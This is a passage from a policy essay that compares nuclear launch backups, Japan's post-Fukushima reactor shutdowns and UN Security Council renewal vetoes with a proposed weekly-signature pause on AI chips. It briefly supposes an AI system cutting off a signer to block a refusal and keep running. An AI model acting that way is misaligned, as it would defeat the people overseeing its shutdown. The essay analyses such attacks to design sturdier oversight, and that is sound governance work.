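The Soviet Union built a system to get a launch order through after an attack had destroyed its leadership. Western writers often call it the Dead Hand, and some describe it as a machine that would start a nuclear war by itself. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes a more limited arrangement:

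1. In peacetime the missile forces are physically unable to carry out a launch order.
2. When the warning system reports an attack, the leaders can send a "preliminary command". It connects the launch network and gives a reserve command post conditional authority to act.
3. Leaders who survive wait for confirmation, usually nuclear explosions on their own territory, and then decide whether to retaliate.
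4. If the reserve post confirms nuclear explosions and has lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post, it can issue the launch order itself.
5. Perimeter's command missiles can then fly over the country and transmit the order directly to the silos, bypassing every headquarters in between.

The preliminary command is not a launch order, so leaders could send it on evidence too weak to justify a launch. *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019) reports that in today's Russia the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have a terminal in a briefcase, and that permission to use nuclear weapons requires a code from at least two of them. An enemy can block this 2-of-3 start permission only by preventing two of the three from sending their codes.

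The command missiles are well documented. Blair describes a test on 13 November 1984 that American intelligence tracked. A radio station near Moscow sent the order to a command missile at a test site, and the missile took off automatically. It relayed the order from space to a second missile in Kazakhstan, which launched towards Kamchatka. Blair reconstructed the purpose of the test from interviews with people who designed and operated the system, and American officials corroborated key details.

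It is less clear how much choice the crew of the reserve post would have. Blair called the apparatus almost totally automated. He described sensors that would detect nearby explosions and a break in communications, and a small team that would carry out "certain mechanical procedures". Podvig writes that the crew's autonomy is unknown, but that Soviet documents make a fully automatic response unlikely. In the 1980s, Soviet officials discussed switching on an automatic mode during a crisis and telling the enemy, presumably to discourage a decapitation strike. The idea lacked support among the leaders, and the system never operated that way. Podvig's account seems stronger because it draws on internal documents that became available later. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* compares Perimeter with a set of American communications rockets, which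 also needed a human decision.

The system's current state is uncertain. A retired Russian colonel wrote that it went out of service in June 1995, but the commander of the missile forces said in 2011 that it was on duty. *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?* reports that General Viktor Yesin, a former chief of the forces' main staff, later said that it was working and had been improved. The two generals' statements are better evidence than the colonel's, though neither general described what the system can do without Russia's leaders. Ryabikhin mentions a report that the system uses artificial intelligence to monitor its sensors, but describes the report as unconfirmed.

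Perimeter may have made Soviet leaders less inclined to strike first. In an interview published by the National Security Archive, the Soviet specialist Surikov said that the country had planned for pre-emption because its best-informed leaders did not trust their control system or missiles to survive an attack and respond. Podvig argues instead that the Soviet Union had no plan for a first strike on American strategic forces and expected to retaliate with whatever survived. In either case, leaders who trusted a backup would have had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning.

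### What each country took silence to mean

None of the three countries treated silence alone as an order to fire. Each also looked for evidence of an attack, but they differed in who would judge it.

| Arrangement | What silence means | Who then decides | Error that becomes more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked weapons with no backup | The weapons stay locked | Nobody | No retaliation after a real attack |
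| American advance authority | After a confirmed attack, a commander may act | A senior commander | A local or accidental attack leads to nuclear war |
| British letters | After long checks, the commander opens the letter | The prime minister in advance, or the commander if the letter leaves it to him | The commander mistakes a communications failure for the end of the government |
| Soviet Perimeter | After a preliminary command and nuclear explosions, a reserve post may act | The post's crew, on Podvig's account | An accidental or isolated explosion leads to a full retaliation |

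Requiring several conditions makes a mistaken launch less likely only if one accident cannot satisfy them all. A single nuclear explosion in Moscow during a crisis might register on Perimeter's sensors and also cut off the leadership and the General Staff. Podvig notes that Soviet leaders might have chosen not to retaliate against a single explosion, assuming it was an accident. If the explosion had killed them, the crew of the reserve post would have had to make the same judgement with less information. Analysts at RAND list the Dead Hand falsely indicating an attack as one of three routes to an unintended nuclear war.

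### Attacks on the weekly signers

Buterin's soft pause has the same weakness, except that an attack on the signers would stop chips that are already running, whereas a decapitation strike aims to prevent a launch. The attacker would need to silence only one of the three bodies, and could choose the least protected.

Most of the damage from stopped chips would be reversible, because the chips could start again once the missing signer recovered or a successor took over its key. A country that fails to retaliate may never have another chance, so a nuclear power needs a backup that acts within hours more than the signers do.

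Lost contact is also harder to interpret for AI chips than for nuclear weapons. If a country's leaders cannot be reached amid nuclear explosions, someone has probably attacked, and that is the emergency the country kept the weapons for. If a signer cannot be reached, the cause might be a broken cable or a saboteur who wants AI stopped. An AI system might also have cut off the signer to prevent a refusal and keep running, in which case the chips should stop.

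One remedy that does not change what silence means is for each body to split its key among several offices in different countries, much as Frankel wanted to split his destruct codes. Suppose an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of silencing any one office, independently of the others. If each body has a single office, the chance that at least one body fails to sign is 27 per cent. If each has five offices and any three can produce its signature, the chance falls to about 2.5 per cent. A flaw in software that all the offices share would undo much of this benefit. The offices would also have to comply when their body decided to refuse.

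### Stand-in signers

The signers could also appoint deputies, as British prime ministers can. If a deputy may sign at any time, a body can halt the chips only when both the principal and the deputy refuse to sign, which weakens its power to refuse. Suppose again that each signer has a 50 per cent chance of wrongly signing when the danger is real. If every body had one deputy who judged independently but was just as likely to be wrong, each body's chance of wrongly signing would rise to 75 per cent. The system would miss 42 per cent of warranted halts, instead of 12.5 per cent.

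The rules could allow the deputy to act only when the principal is silent. The principal would then have to announce a refusal instead of just withholding a signature, and the deputy would have to check for that announcement. Eisenhower's time limit would help, since the deputy's authority could end as soon as the principal was back in contact.

But letting a deputy take over gives a different group a motive to attack. People who want AI halted have a reason to cut off a signer if the chips stop when that signer can't be reached. If a deputy who is likely to sign takes over instead, a company or government gains by cutting off a signer it expects to refuse. It might also try to influence the choice of deputy, which would probably attract less attention than an attack.

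### Signatures prepared in advance

A signer could also prepare signatures for future weeks. If all three bodies published eight weeks' worth and added another set every week, an attacker who destroyed one of them would not stop any chips for about eight weeks, which would leave time to find a successor.

The same stock of signatures would also keep the chips running for about eight weeks after an honest signer refused to issue any more. Let *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ be the number of weeks for which each body has already issued signatures. Under a 3-of-3 rule, the chips can run until the shortest of these supplies is exhausted:

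running time = min(*w*₁, *w*₂, *w*₃).

This holds whether the signer is dead, cut off or refusing, so no signer can halt the chips during any week covered by the protection against an attack. A body could keep its power to halt them by refusing to prepare any signatures, but it would then be the obvious target.

Signing ahead also has the defect that Johnson's advisers found in the Furtherance orders. Anyone who signs in advance for the eighth week approves that week's AI work before the relevant evidence exists. If a dangerous result appeared in the second week, the owners would already have approval for the remaining six.

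The signers could regain the power to halt the chips only if they could revoke signatures they had already issued. But the chips would keep running unless the revocation reached them, so their owners could prevent a halt by blocking it. The chips could instead require new proof every week that nobody had revoked the signatures. That proof would amount to a weekly signature, and an attacker could again stop the chips by preventing whoever supplied it from sending it.

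A closer parallel to the British letters would be to give the prepared signatures to a custodian, who would release one set at a time if the signer fell silent. The signer could revoke the unreleased signatures by telling the custodian to destroy them, and the chips' owners could not block that message just by isolating their data centres. The message would still be a stop order, because the custodian would keep releasing signatures if it never arrived. An attacker who wanted the chips to run could cut the link between signer and custodian, and a disloyal custodian could ignore the signer.

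The custodian would at least have more time than a submarine commander had under the 1983 rule, since a weekly permission could leave several days to find out why a signer had stopped responding. The signer could limit the damage from a mistake by depositing only two or three weeks of signatures, and the custodian could destroy them whenever the body's leadership changed, as Britain does with its letters. If the signer were still out of reach when the signatures ran out, the chips would stop.

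## How Japan's reactors all stopped after Fukushima

Japan had 54 nuclear reactors at 17 sites in February 2011 (Nakazawa and Tatsumi, 2021, *Disagreeing with 'local agreement'*). They supplied nearly a third of its electricity. The last one still running shut down on 5 May 2012. Most had stopped for routine inspections and had not received permission to restart. Parliament had passed no law to close them, and no minister had ordered a general halt.

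### How inspections became shutdowns

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and cut the power to its cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. Some reactors elsewhere also stopped that day, and one of them, Tokai 2, has not run since (Japan Atomic Industrial Forum, *Current Status of Nuclear Power Plants in Japan*, 2026). In May 2011 Prime Minister Naoto Kan asked the owner of the Hamaoka plant to halt two running reactors and not to restart a third. He had no legal power to order this, but the company complied.

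The other reactors stopped one by one as their routine inspections came due. Japanese operators take each reactor offline for inspection every 13 to 18 months, according to World Nuclear News' *Last Japanese reactor in outage*, so each one in effect ran on a permission that had to be renewed. The inspection of Tomari 3, on the northern island of Hokkaido, was due to take about 71 days. After the accident, the government also required "stress tests" of how well a plant could withstand extreme events, and operators had to do the first phase while the reactor was offline for inspection. Reactors that went offline did not restart, and by 21 February 2012 only two were running, according to World Nuclear News' *Last Kansai reactor goes off line* (2012). Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 stopped in March and Tomari 3 in May, which left Japan without nuclear power for the first time since 1970. A Japanese press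 article reprinted in INEB's *Official wavering made nuclear-free dreams a reality* found "no concerted policy" behind the shutdown.

In the spring of 2012 a restart took four steps:

1. The operator carried out the stress test and sent the results to the national safety agency.
2. The agency reviewed them, and a separate safety commission checked its work.
3. The prime minister and other ministers decided whether to seek the restart.
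4. The host town and its prefecture (Japan's equivalent of a province) gave or withheld their consent.

The fourth step rested on custom. Quintana (2012) reports in *What Price Nuclear Zero for Japan?* that a government spokesman said consulting local authorities "is not based on legal requirements". Nakazawa and Tatsumi explain that local governments have no legal authority over restarts, but that mayors have long exercised a veto in practice, generally based on safety agreements with the power companies. The agreement at Hamaoka does not clearly require consent, and a supplementary document calls only for consultation.

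This reliance on local consensus only partly explains the indefinite shutdowns, although UPI (2012), citing The Washington Post, gave it as the reason. Quintana reports that by early May the companies had submitted test results for 19 of the 50 reactors that remained after Japan wrote off four at Fukushima Daiichi, and the authorities had cleared three. Local refusal alone could have been holding up three reactors at most, because the rest were still waiting for the companies or the national agencies. Several parties could each keep a reactor off, including the national government, which wanted the reactors running again.

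### The person who signs

A governor who consented to a restart could expect to be blamed for an accident. The governor of Saga, who agreed to one, said that a governor's role "is not clear" and that it had been "quite a difficult decision to make", according to JAIF. When the mayor of Takahama consented, Greenpeace accused him by name of risking the safety of his own citizens. Consenting had already left the mayor of Genkai exposed in July 2011. He approved a restart, the government announced the stress tests two days later, and he withdrew his approval the day after that.

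Refusing a restart cost a governor's own prefecture much less than it cost the rest of Japan. A forecast that Quintana cites put the extra cost of imports from a complete nuclear shutdown at about $100 million a day, or $2 million per reactor if spread evenly over 50 reactors. On that basis, keeping shut the two reactors that the government wanted to restart at the Ohi plant in Fukui Prefecture would have cost $4 million a day. If everyone in Japan had shared that equally, the 800,000 or so people of Fukui would have paid about 0.6 per cent of it, or roughly $25,000 a day, and everyone else nearly $4 million. Fukui would also have been among the first places to suffer in an accident.

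But some people near a plant lose far more than the average person when it closes. Jobs are scarce in such places, and an academic from a neighbouring prefecture told DW that people around Kashiwazaki-Kariwa often have to choose between working at the plant, working for the local government and moving to Tokyo. Polls fit this account. In April 2012, 54 per cent of residents in Ohi's host town backed the restart, against 32 per cent in neighbouring towns. In a separate national poll, only 16 per cent favoured restarts and 59 per cent opposed them. A governor who withheld consent may have been protecting himself from blame, but he may also have been doing what most voters wanted.

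It was also unclear whose consent a restart required. Kyoto and Shiga, the prefectures next to Fukui, demanded stronger guarantees, though the government did not consider their approval strictly necessary. The Japan Times' *Debate growing over 'local' reactor consent* (2012) described this as a dilemma for Tokyo. After the accident, the government extended emergency planning to about 30 kilometres from each plant, and towns inside the new zones also wanted a say. Hamaoka had seven such towns, and Nakazawa and Tatsumi write that a restart would have been almost impossible if all seven had to agree. The plant operator's 2016 safety agreement with them did not mention consent.

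Opposition to restarting the Ohi reactors weakened when a summer power shortage seemed likely. The local power company, Kansai Electric, expected to fall 16.3 per cent short of peak demand, and an independent committee still put the gap at 15 per cent. The mayor of Osaka, a fierce opponent of restarts, dropped his resistance at the end of May. Fukui's governor consented in June, and both reactors were running again in July.

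### What localities asked for

Osaka had sent the government eight conditions, including new safety tests under completely rewritten standards and safety agreements between power companies and every prefecture within 100 kilometres of a plant. Such demands had a long history. Japan gives special grants to areas that host power plants, and the companies have compensated fishermen and landowners and donated to local governments. More recently, critics described large cash offers around Kashiwazaki-Kariwa as attempts to buy trust, according to Modern Diplomacy's *When Trust Becomes Japan's Most Expensive Energy Source* (2025).

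Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, in Niigata Prefecture, is the world's largest nuclear plant. Its owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), also owned the wrecked plant at Fukushima. In March 2024 the national government asked Niigata to accept a restart, and the governor, Hideyo Hanazumi, took about 20 months to agree. JAIF quotes him as saying that risks can never fall to zero but that "vague anxieties" could not justify a halt. On 22 December 2025 the prefectural assembly passed a resolution supporting his staying in office, and he formally consented to the restart the next day.

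Niigata had first asked the government to confirm what it would do on seven points. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *柏崎刈羽原発の再稼働で新潟県が確認した7項目、国が進捗を報告 避難路88か所は完了なし* (2026), compared the promises with the results eleven months later. Five of the subjects were:

| Subject | Position by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Evacuation roads | 88 places need work: 81 in survey or design, 7 under construction, none finished |
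| Shelters | About 50 planned over five years; work begun on 24, mostly design |
| Protection from attack | Drone exclusion zone widened from about 300 to 1,000 metres |
| Oversight of TEPCO | A government team had met twice, the second time for 20 minutes |
| Grants | About ¥12 billion for Niigata this fiscal year; no answer on extending them to the whole 30-kilometre zone |

Only the grants look much like a payment Niigata won by withholding consent, and it would probably have received some of that money anyway. A wider evacuation road makes an accident less deadly, so a governor who cared only about safety would ask for one too. The slow progress also shows the limits of one-time consent. Niigata had its strongest bargaining position before December 2025, but it accepted promises that would take the government years to carry out.

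### What the halt cost

The forecast of $100 million a day assumed that Japan would burn an extra 465,000 barrels of oil a day. That much oil cost about half the sum at the time, so the figure probably included gas as well. The forecast turned out to be about right, as official estimates later put the extra fuel cost at about ¥3.6 trillion for fiscal year 2013, or roughly ¥10 billion a day. *Japan Crushes Resistance to Restart Nuclear Power Plants* (2015) rejects the government's claim that fuel imports had caused an economic crisis.

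The extra fuel also made electricity more expensive, by up to 38 per cent in some regions. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) estimated that the higher prices caused at least 1,280 additional deaths from 2011 to 2014 in Japan's 21 largest cities, which have 28 per cent of the population. Prices rose most in the regions that had relied most on nuclear power, so the economists could compare regions. They measured how much electricity use fell as prices rose, and found that very cold weather killed more people where electricity had become more expensive, as it would if people were heating their homes less.

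The study's first version concluded that halting nuclear power had contributed to more deaths than the accident. It compared the halt with an estimated 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation over the longer term. If all of these count, the accident's total is 1,362, slightly more than the figure for the 21 cities. The conclusion then holds only if the halt also contributed to deaths in the rest of the country, which is likely, but the study had no data for those places. The abstract of the published version no longer makes the comparison.

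He and Tanaka (2023), in *Energy Saving May Kill*, studied the government's electricity-saving campaigns rather than electricity prices. Targets varied by region and over time, and where they were stricter, more people died on extremely hot days, mainly because households used less air conditioning. EPIC, an energy research institute at the University of Chicago, gives their estimate as 7,710 premature deaths a year from 2011 to 2015, most among the elderly. The total, about 38,500, is far higher than Neidell and colleagues found.

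He and Tanaka also found that appeals and other non-financial incentives explained most of the fall in electricity use. This complicates the earlier study, because a region that lost a lot of nuclear power was likely to get both a large price rise and a strict savings target, so their effects are hard to separate. Both totals are statistical estimates, and nobody can identify the individual victims. This affected governors' incentives, because a governor who refused to sign was unlikely to face a bereaved family who blamed him for it.

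### Germany's written orders

Germany responded to the same accident with orders and legislation. Within days, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government and the German states shut the seven oldest reactors for three months. That summer, parliament amended the Atomic Energy Act to keep those seven closed, along with another that was already idle, and to set closing dates for the remaining nine, the last in 2022. The first closures removed more than 8 gigawatts, close to 5 per cent of the country's generating capacity. When gas ran short in 2022, parliament had to pass another law to keep the last three reactors open for a few more months. They closed in April 2023.

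Because German ministers had acted openly, the owners could challenge their decisions in court. The energy company RWE sued over the order to close its Biblis plant and won, partly because the state of Hesse had not given it a hearing. In 2021 the federal government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion in compensation for the phase-out. A Japanese company waiting for a governor's consent had no comparable order to take to court, because the governor had not legally decided anything.

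Germany's halt was nevertheless more lasting. Its parliament had decided to give up nuclear power, whereas Japan's reactors were still there for a later government to restart.

### The case for the long stop

Japan had good reasons to keep its reactors off, whatever the default had been. Until 2012 the same ministry both promoted nuclear power and housed its regulator. Parliament then created an independent Nuclear Regulation Authority, which issued much stricter requirements in 2013 for withstanding earthquakes, tsunamis, loss of power and terrorist attacks. Since then a reactor has needed the authority's approval to restart, as well as what the industry ministry (METI) calls "understanding from local communities" in *The Restart of Nuclear Power Plants*.

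World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Japan* records that the new regulator refused permission for Tsuruga 2 in November 2024 after concluding that an active fault ran under the site. In January 2026 it emerged that the owner of Hamaoka had falsified earthquake data, and the regulator later announced that the company had also tried to hide data from investigators. In September the president and chairman resigned and the company withdrew its application to restart two reactors, according to *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026). A company willing to falsify its data could have kept its reactors running for a long time if the system had let them operate until somebody proved them dangerous.

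This argument is stronger for the years after 2013 than for the first 14 months. By May 2012 the authorities had not finished checking most of the reactors, so they had not found them unsafe. Later, safety work often took longer than local politics. At the Shimane plant, local approval came almost a year after the regulator's, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada. Tokai 2 passed the regulator's main review in 2018, and its owner now expects to finish the building work in 2029. Courts also intervened. In 2014, for example, citizens won a ruling against Ohi (*Abe's nuclear renaissance ignores stiff opposition*, The Japan Times, 2014). In *All Politics is Local*, Aldrich and Fraser (2017) concluded from five case studies and nearly thirty interviews that courts, the regulator and governors mattered more than town councils or the age of a reactor. They found that reactors stayed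 off because of combinations of vetoes and physical conditions, and did not credit any single "heroic" governor.

### Restarts up to late 2026

The two Ohi reactors stopped for inspection in September 2013, and Japan again had no nuclear power until Sendai 1 restarted in August 2015. By July 2026, 15 reactors had restarted. Another 18 still needed permission, and the owners of eight had not applied for it, according to World Nuclear Association's *Japan*. Inspections become routine again once a plant has restarted. Genkai 3, for example, stopped for one on 30 June 2026 and restarted on 27 October, according to Fukuoka Now's *Genkai reactor 3 restarts after inspection*.

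Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 restarted in January 2026, after nearly 14 years offline, and began commercial operation on 16 April. Unit 7 has local consent but cannot run because it missed the 13 October 2025 deadline for its backup facility. Each reactor needs one that could protect it after a terrorist attack, such as a deliberate plane crash. TEPCO had hoped to finish unit 7's facility in August 2029. 日本時事新聞 reports in *柏崎刈羽原発のテロ対策施設、工事工程を見直しへ コンクリートに不均一な仕上がり* (2026) that TEPCO announced a further delay on 26 November 2026, partly because of uneven concrete. Haberler's *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (2026) puts the delay at more than a year.

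Unit 6 faced the same problem. Its deadline was 1 September 2029, and TEPCO's provisional completion date was two years later. In September 2026, however, the regulator changed the rule so that the five years allowed for the work began later, when a reactor passed its final checks before use, which moved unit 6's deadline to April 2031. The change did not apply to unit 7 or Tokai 2, two idle reactors whose deadlines had already passed. The regulator based the five years on how long reviews and construction take, and it left out these two reactors partly because their work was under way and had published completion dates. Those reasons may be sound, but the change gave more time to a running reactor and not to two idle ones.

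### What weekly signers would face

Buterin's three signers would probably behave differently from Japan's governors at first. The reactors were already off when governors were asked for consent, so refusing caused no visible change. The signers would be deciding while the chips were running, and a refusal would shut them down within days. Whoever refused would be blamed for the shutdown, so signing would be the safe choice for a nervous official while all was going well.

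After a halt, the signers would be in the same position as Japan's governors. The chips would be off, the cost would be spread over the whole world, and anyone who signed would share responsibility for whatever the machines did next. Under a 3-of-3 rule, all three would have to take that risk. If each were independently 80 per cent likely to be ready to sign after a year, the chance that all three were ready would be 51 per cent. Buterin's rule has no mechanism to end a pause on time, so a pause could overrun, as did Japan's inspections, which were meant to last a few months.

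More parties might also demand that a restart require their signature, as the towns around Hamaoka did. If an AI system caused a disaster in a country with no say over any of the three signing bodies, that country would have a strong claim to a signature of its own. Each added signature would make a restart harder and, by the formula for the price of a signature, give one more party a veto to sell.

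Japan's halt was much gentler than a halt of AI chips would be. The reactors stopped one after another over almost 14 months, so the electricity companies could forecast the summer's shortages region by region, bring gas and oil plants into use and ask customers to save power, and most of the lights stayed on. A missing signature would stop every industrial AI chip in the world within a week, with no idle stock of other chips to replace them. Staggering the expiry dates would make the halt more gradual, as Japan's was. If a quarter of the chips needed a new signature each week, a refusal would take four weeks to stop them all, and hospitals and banks could move their most important work to the chips with the most time left. But some dangerous systems would also keep running for up to four weeks after a signer refused.

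## Vetoes over renewal in the UN Security Council

Unlike Japan's governors, who held up reactors without any legal power to do so, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have a formal veto. A resolution passes only if at least nine of the Council's 15 members vote for it and no permanent member votes against it. When the Council failed to agree, UN sanctions on Iran came back into force in 2025 and a UN operation to deliver aid to Syria ended in 2023.

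### How sanctions on Iran could return without a vote for them

Between 2006 and 2010 the Council adopted six resolutions against Iran's nuclear programme. In July 2015 Iran accepted limits on the programme in a deal with the five permanent members, Germany and the European Union. Resolution 2231 endorsed the deal, lifted the sanctions and set up a procedure for restoring them, known as the "snapback". Security Council Report (2025), from a research group that follows the Council, and UN News (2025) describe how it worked:

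1. A party that suspected another of "significant non-performance" took the matter to a joint commission, which had up to 35 days to settle it.
2. If that failed, the party could notify the Council.
3. The Council had 30 days to vote on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If no member had proposed one after ten days, the Council's president had to.
4. If the resolution failed, the old sanctions applied again automatically.

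Ordinarily, Russia or China could have vetoed any new sanctions. Under this procedure, the Council voted on a resolution to continue the relief, so a veto could only end it. France or Britain could restore the sanctions alone by complaining and then vetoing the resolution, even if the other 14 members objected. Germany could complain but had no veto, so it would have needed a permanent member to cast one or seven of the 15 members to withhold their support.

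The drafters chose this default because Iran could restart its centrifuges at any time, whereas Western governments that had lifted the sanctions would have needed Russian and Chinese consent to restore them. The snapback removed that obstacle and made the threat of renewed sanctions credible. Russia and China voted for it, probably in part because the power to restore sanctions would end on 18 October 2025, when the Council was due to drop the Iranian nuclear issue.

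The drafters were less careful about who could complain, although the list of holders has to be beyond dispute when any one of them can order a halt. The United States left the deal in 2018 but argued in a document published by the United Nations (2020) that the resolution still gave it a fixed right to start the snapback. Most other members disagreed, and the Council did not act on the American complaint.

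### Thirty days in 2025

France, Germany and Britain notified the Council on 28 August 2025, according to the draft resolution reproduced by the Jewish Virtual Library. On 8 September, South Korea, which held the presidency, proposed the resolution to continue the relief, but it did not schedule a vote immediately because talks were continuing (Security Council Report, 2025).

The three governments had offered to extend Resolution 2231 if Iran resumed cooperation with the UN's nuclear inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), dealt with concerns about its enriched uranium, and returned seriously to negotiations. On 9 September Iran and the IAEA agreed on how inspections might resume. Russia considered this serious progress. France replied that Iran had still not met "a minimal demand", which was to say where 450 kilograms of enriched uranium were.

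| Date | Vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September | Continue the sanctions relief | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| 26 September | Extend Resolution 2231 by six months, as Russia and China proposed | 4 | 9 | 2 |

Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia cast the four votes in favour of both resolutions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* and *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The sanctions on Iran returned on 27 September.

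Each resolution received only four votes in favour and would have failed without any vetoes, so the reversed veto was not tested. The default still decided the outcome. If the three governments had needed a new resolution to impose sanctions, Russia could have vetoed it even if their nine votes had been enough to pass it.

Once they had complained, the three governments could wait, and Iran had to offer enough to change their minds. But they had little time, because the 30-day period for a complaint made after 18 September would not have ended before the procedure expired. If they had accepted a vague promise and Iran had broken it in November, they could no longer have used snapback. An approaching expiry date gives the holder of a power to halt a reason to use it.

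### Disputed sanctions

"There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback," Russia's ambassador said on 26 September. Russia and China maintain that the complaint was invalid and that the sanctions ended for good on 18 October 2025. Most of the Council holds that the sanctions bind every country. France was still arguing the point with Russia and China in a June 2026 debate, according to a United Nations transcript.

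Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026) describes how the dispute affected the committee that oversees the sanctions. The Council could not agree on a chair, so the United States, which held the presidency in March 2026, did the chair's work that month and drafted a report on the committee's first six months. The committee had held no meetings but had received nine requests for exemptions from the asset freeze. Russia and China had answered each request by writing that they did not consider themselves bound, and they blocked the report, which needed consensus. They also tried to stop the Council from discussing the committee but lost 11 to 2 in a procedural vote, where vetoes do not apply. The nine requests suggest that at least some governments took the freeze seriously.

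Russia and China had more success against the experts who were supposed to monitor the sanctions. The sanctions committee has no fixed term, as The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* explains, but the panel of experts had a one-year mandate. Nichols (2026), in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, reports that the Council never appointed the panel's members because appointing them also required consensus. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed a one-year extension of the panel's mandate, although 11 Council members voted for it. The mandate expired nine days later.

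The sanctions on Iran stayed in force after Russia and China vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel monitoring them, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). The veto could end the monitoring because the panel needed renewal, but it could not end the sanctions, which continue without renewal. A Russian veto ended the monitoring of sanctions on North Korea in the same way in March 2024. Other countries then set up their own monitoring team, and France may try something similar for Iran.

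Nobody can force Russia to comply. VOA, the US government's broadcaster, reports that the United States has accused Russia of supplying attack helicopters to Iran in January 2026, in breach of the restored arms embargo. The accusation comes from an adversary, but it is consistent with Russia's position that the embargo no longer exists.

The sanctions have not brought inspectors back to the sites that matter most. Iran had suspended cooperation after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear facilities in June 2025, and it still refuses access to the bombed sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3. A similar report in 2006 led to the first sanctions, but the Council is unlikely to act this time because any new measure would face the ordinary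 veto. A war that began with American and Israeli strikes in February 2026 makes it hard to judge what the sanctions would have achieved alone.

Lifting the sanctions has also become difficult. When the United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June 2026, Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal* (2026) noted that economic relief would have to go through a deeply divided Council. A resolution to end the sanctions would need nine votes and no veto, so either France or Britain could keep them in place alone. Russia and China, which hold that the sanctions do not exist, would have to decide whether to vote to lift them.

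### Aid to Syria, one renewal at a time

In July 2014, during Syria's civil war, the Council allowed the UN to bring food, medicine and other aid into areas outside the government's control without the government's permission. Trucks could use four border crossings. According to Lawfare, the operation helped 4.1 million people, 80 per cent of them women and children. The Council's authorization would lapse unless the Council renewed it.

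| Vote | Crossings | Length of permission |
|---|---|---|
| July 2014 | 4 | 180 days |
| December 2014 to December 2018 (five renewals) | 4 | About a year each time |
| January 2020 | 2 | 6 months |
| July 2020 | 1 | 12 months |
| July 2021 | 1 | 12 months, in two halves |
| July 2022 | 1 | 6 months |
| January 2023 | 1 | 6 months |
| July 2023 | None | Lapsed |

Russia could have closed the crossings by vetoing any of the first five renewals but did not, although abstentions became common from 2017. Russia and China had long argued that deliveries without Syria's consent violated its sovereignty and should be replaced by deliveries through government-held territory. By late 2019 the Syrian government had regained much of the country, and Russia began to use its veto.

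Russia and China cast the first veto in December 2019, three weeks before the deadline, against a proposal to keep three crossings. The other members then gave up two of the original four crossings and accepted a renewal of six months instead of a full year. At the next deadline, in July 2020, Russia and China vetoed two more proposals. The others secured a full-year renewal but lost another crossing, which left only Bab al-Hawa, on the Turkish border.

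In 2021 the Council kept the crossing open for another year, but the second six months depended on a report from the UN secretary-general on the progress of deliveries from government territory. In July 2022 Russia vetoed a 12-month renewal and obtained a six-month renewal instead. Ireland's ambassador, who had helped draft the resolution, said that the "vast majority" of the Council had wanted a year (Global Issues' *Syria* (2022)). In January 2023, during a harsh winter and a cholera outbreak, the Council unanimously agreed to six more months (Global Issues' *Security Council unanimously agrees to extend Syria cross-border aid lifeline* (2023)).

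### The veto of July 2023

Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2023) describes the final negotiation over aid crossings into Syria. Brazil and Switzerland, which drafted the resolution, proposed a 12-month renewal. Some members also wanted two more crossings. Russia wanted six months, no new crossings and a report on how other countries' sanctions were affecting aid. The drafters added mine clearance to the permitted work and new language on deliveries from government territory, and later cut the term to nine months. The United Arab Emirates passed on a suggestion from Russia and Syria for six months, with three more if the Syrian government agreed in writing. The drafters thought most members would reject it.

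The permission expired on 10 July. The next day 13 members voted for a nine-month renewal, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. Russia's own proposal for a six-month renewal got two votes. Before the vote on that proposal, Russia's ambassador said that if it failed, "we can just go ahead and close down the cross-border mechanism", according to the Cyprus Mail's *Russian veto signals end of Turkey based UN aid operation in Syria* (2023).

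Many diplomats had expected another compromise. Russia had vetoed four earlier drafts since 2019, and each time the Council had found a text it could accept. Security Council Report had also thought that an open crossing suited both Russia and Syria. It does not explain why, but a sudden loss of aid might have driven refugees into Turkey, whose cooperation Russia needed. Russia had other things to lose:

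- It would no longer have a renewal to bargain over every six or twelve months.
- France argued that the veto also ended the UN's mandate for "early recovery" work, such as repairs, in the north-west. China had wanted stronger language on that work.
- Thirteen members had publicly taken the other side, and the General Assembly now had to debate the veto.

Russia's alternative had improved a few months earlier, however. After an earthquake in February 2023, the Syrian government had opened two other crossings itself, and diplomats began to cite them as a model for aid without a Council mandate. If the permission lapsed, Russia could hope that aid would continue on Syria's terms, as it had always wanted. In the holdout formula, Russia was the refuser, and it now had little to lose from a halt and may even have stood to gain.

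Two days after the veto, Syria gave the UN permission to use Bab al-Hawa for six months. It attached conditions that the UN's humanitarian office considered incompatible with its work, including a ban on communicating with groups Syria called terrorist. UN convoys did not return to the crossing until September, after a further agreement with Syria.

Before the lapse, about 85 per cent of the aid trucked from Turkey to the north-west went through Bab al-Hawa. Security Council Report (2023) counted 99 trucks at two crossings on 10 July, but only 21 in the following weeks. The 10 July figure may be unusually high because agencies were hurrying to beat the deadline.

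### Who could wait

The same voting rule helped different countries, depending on what would happen if the Council adopted nothing:

| Decision | If no resolution passed | Who needed nine votes and no veto | Who could wait |
|---|---|---|---|
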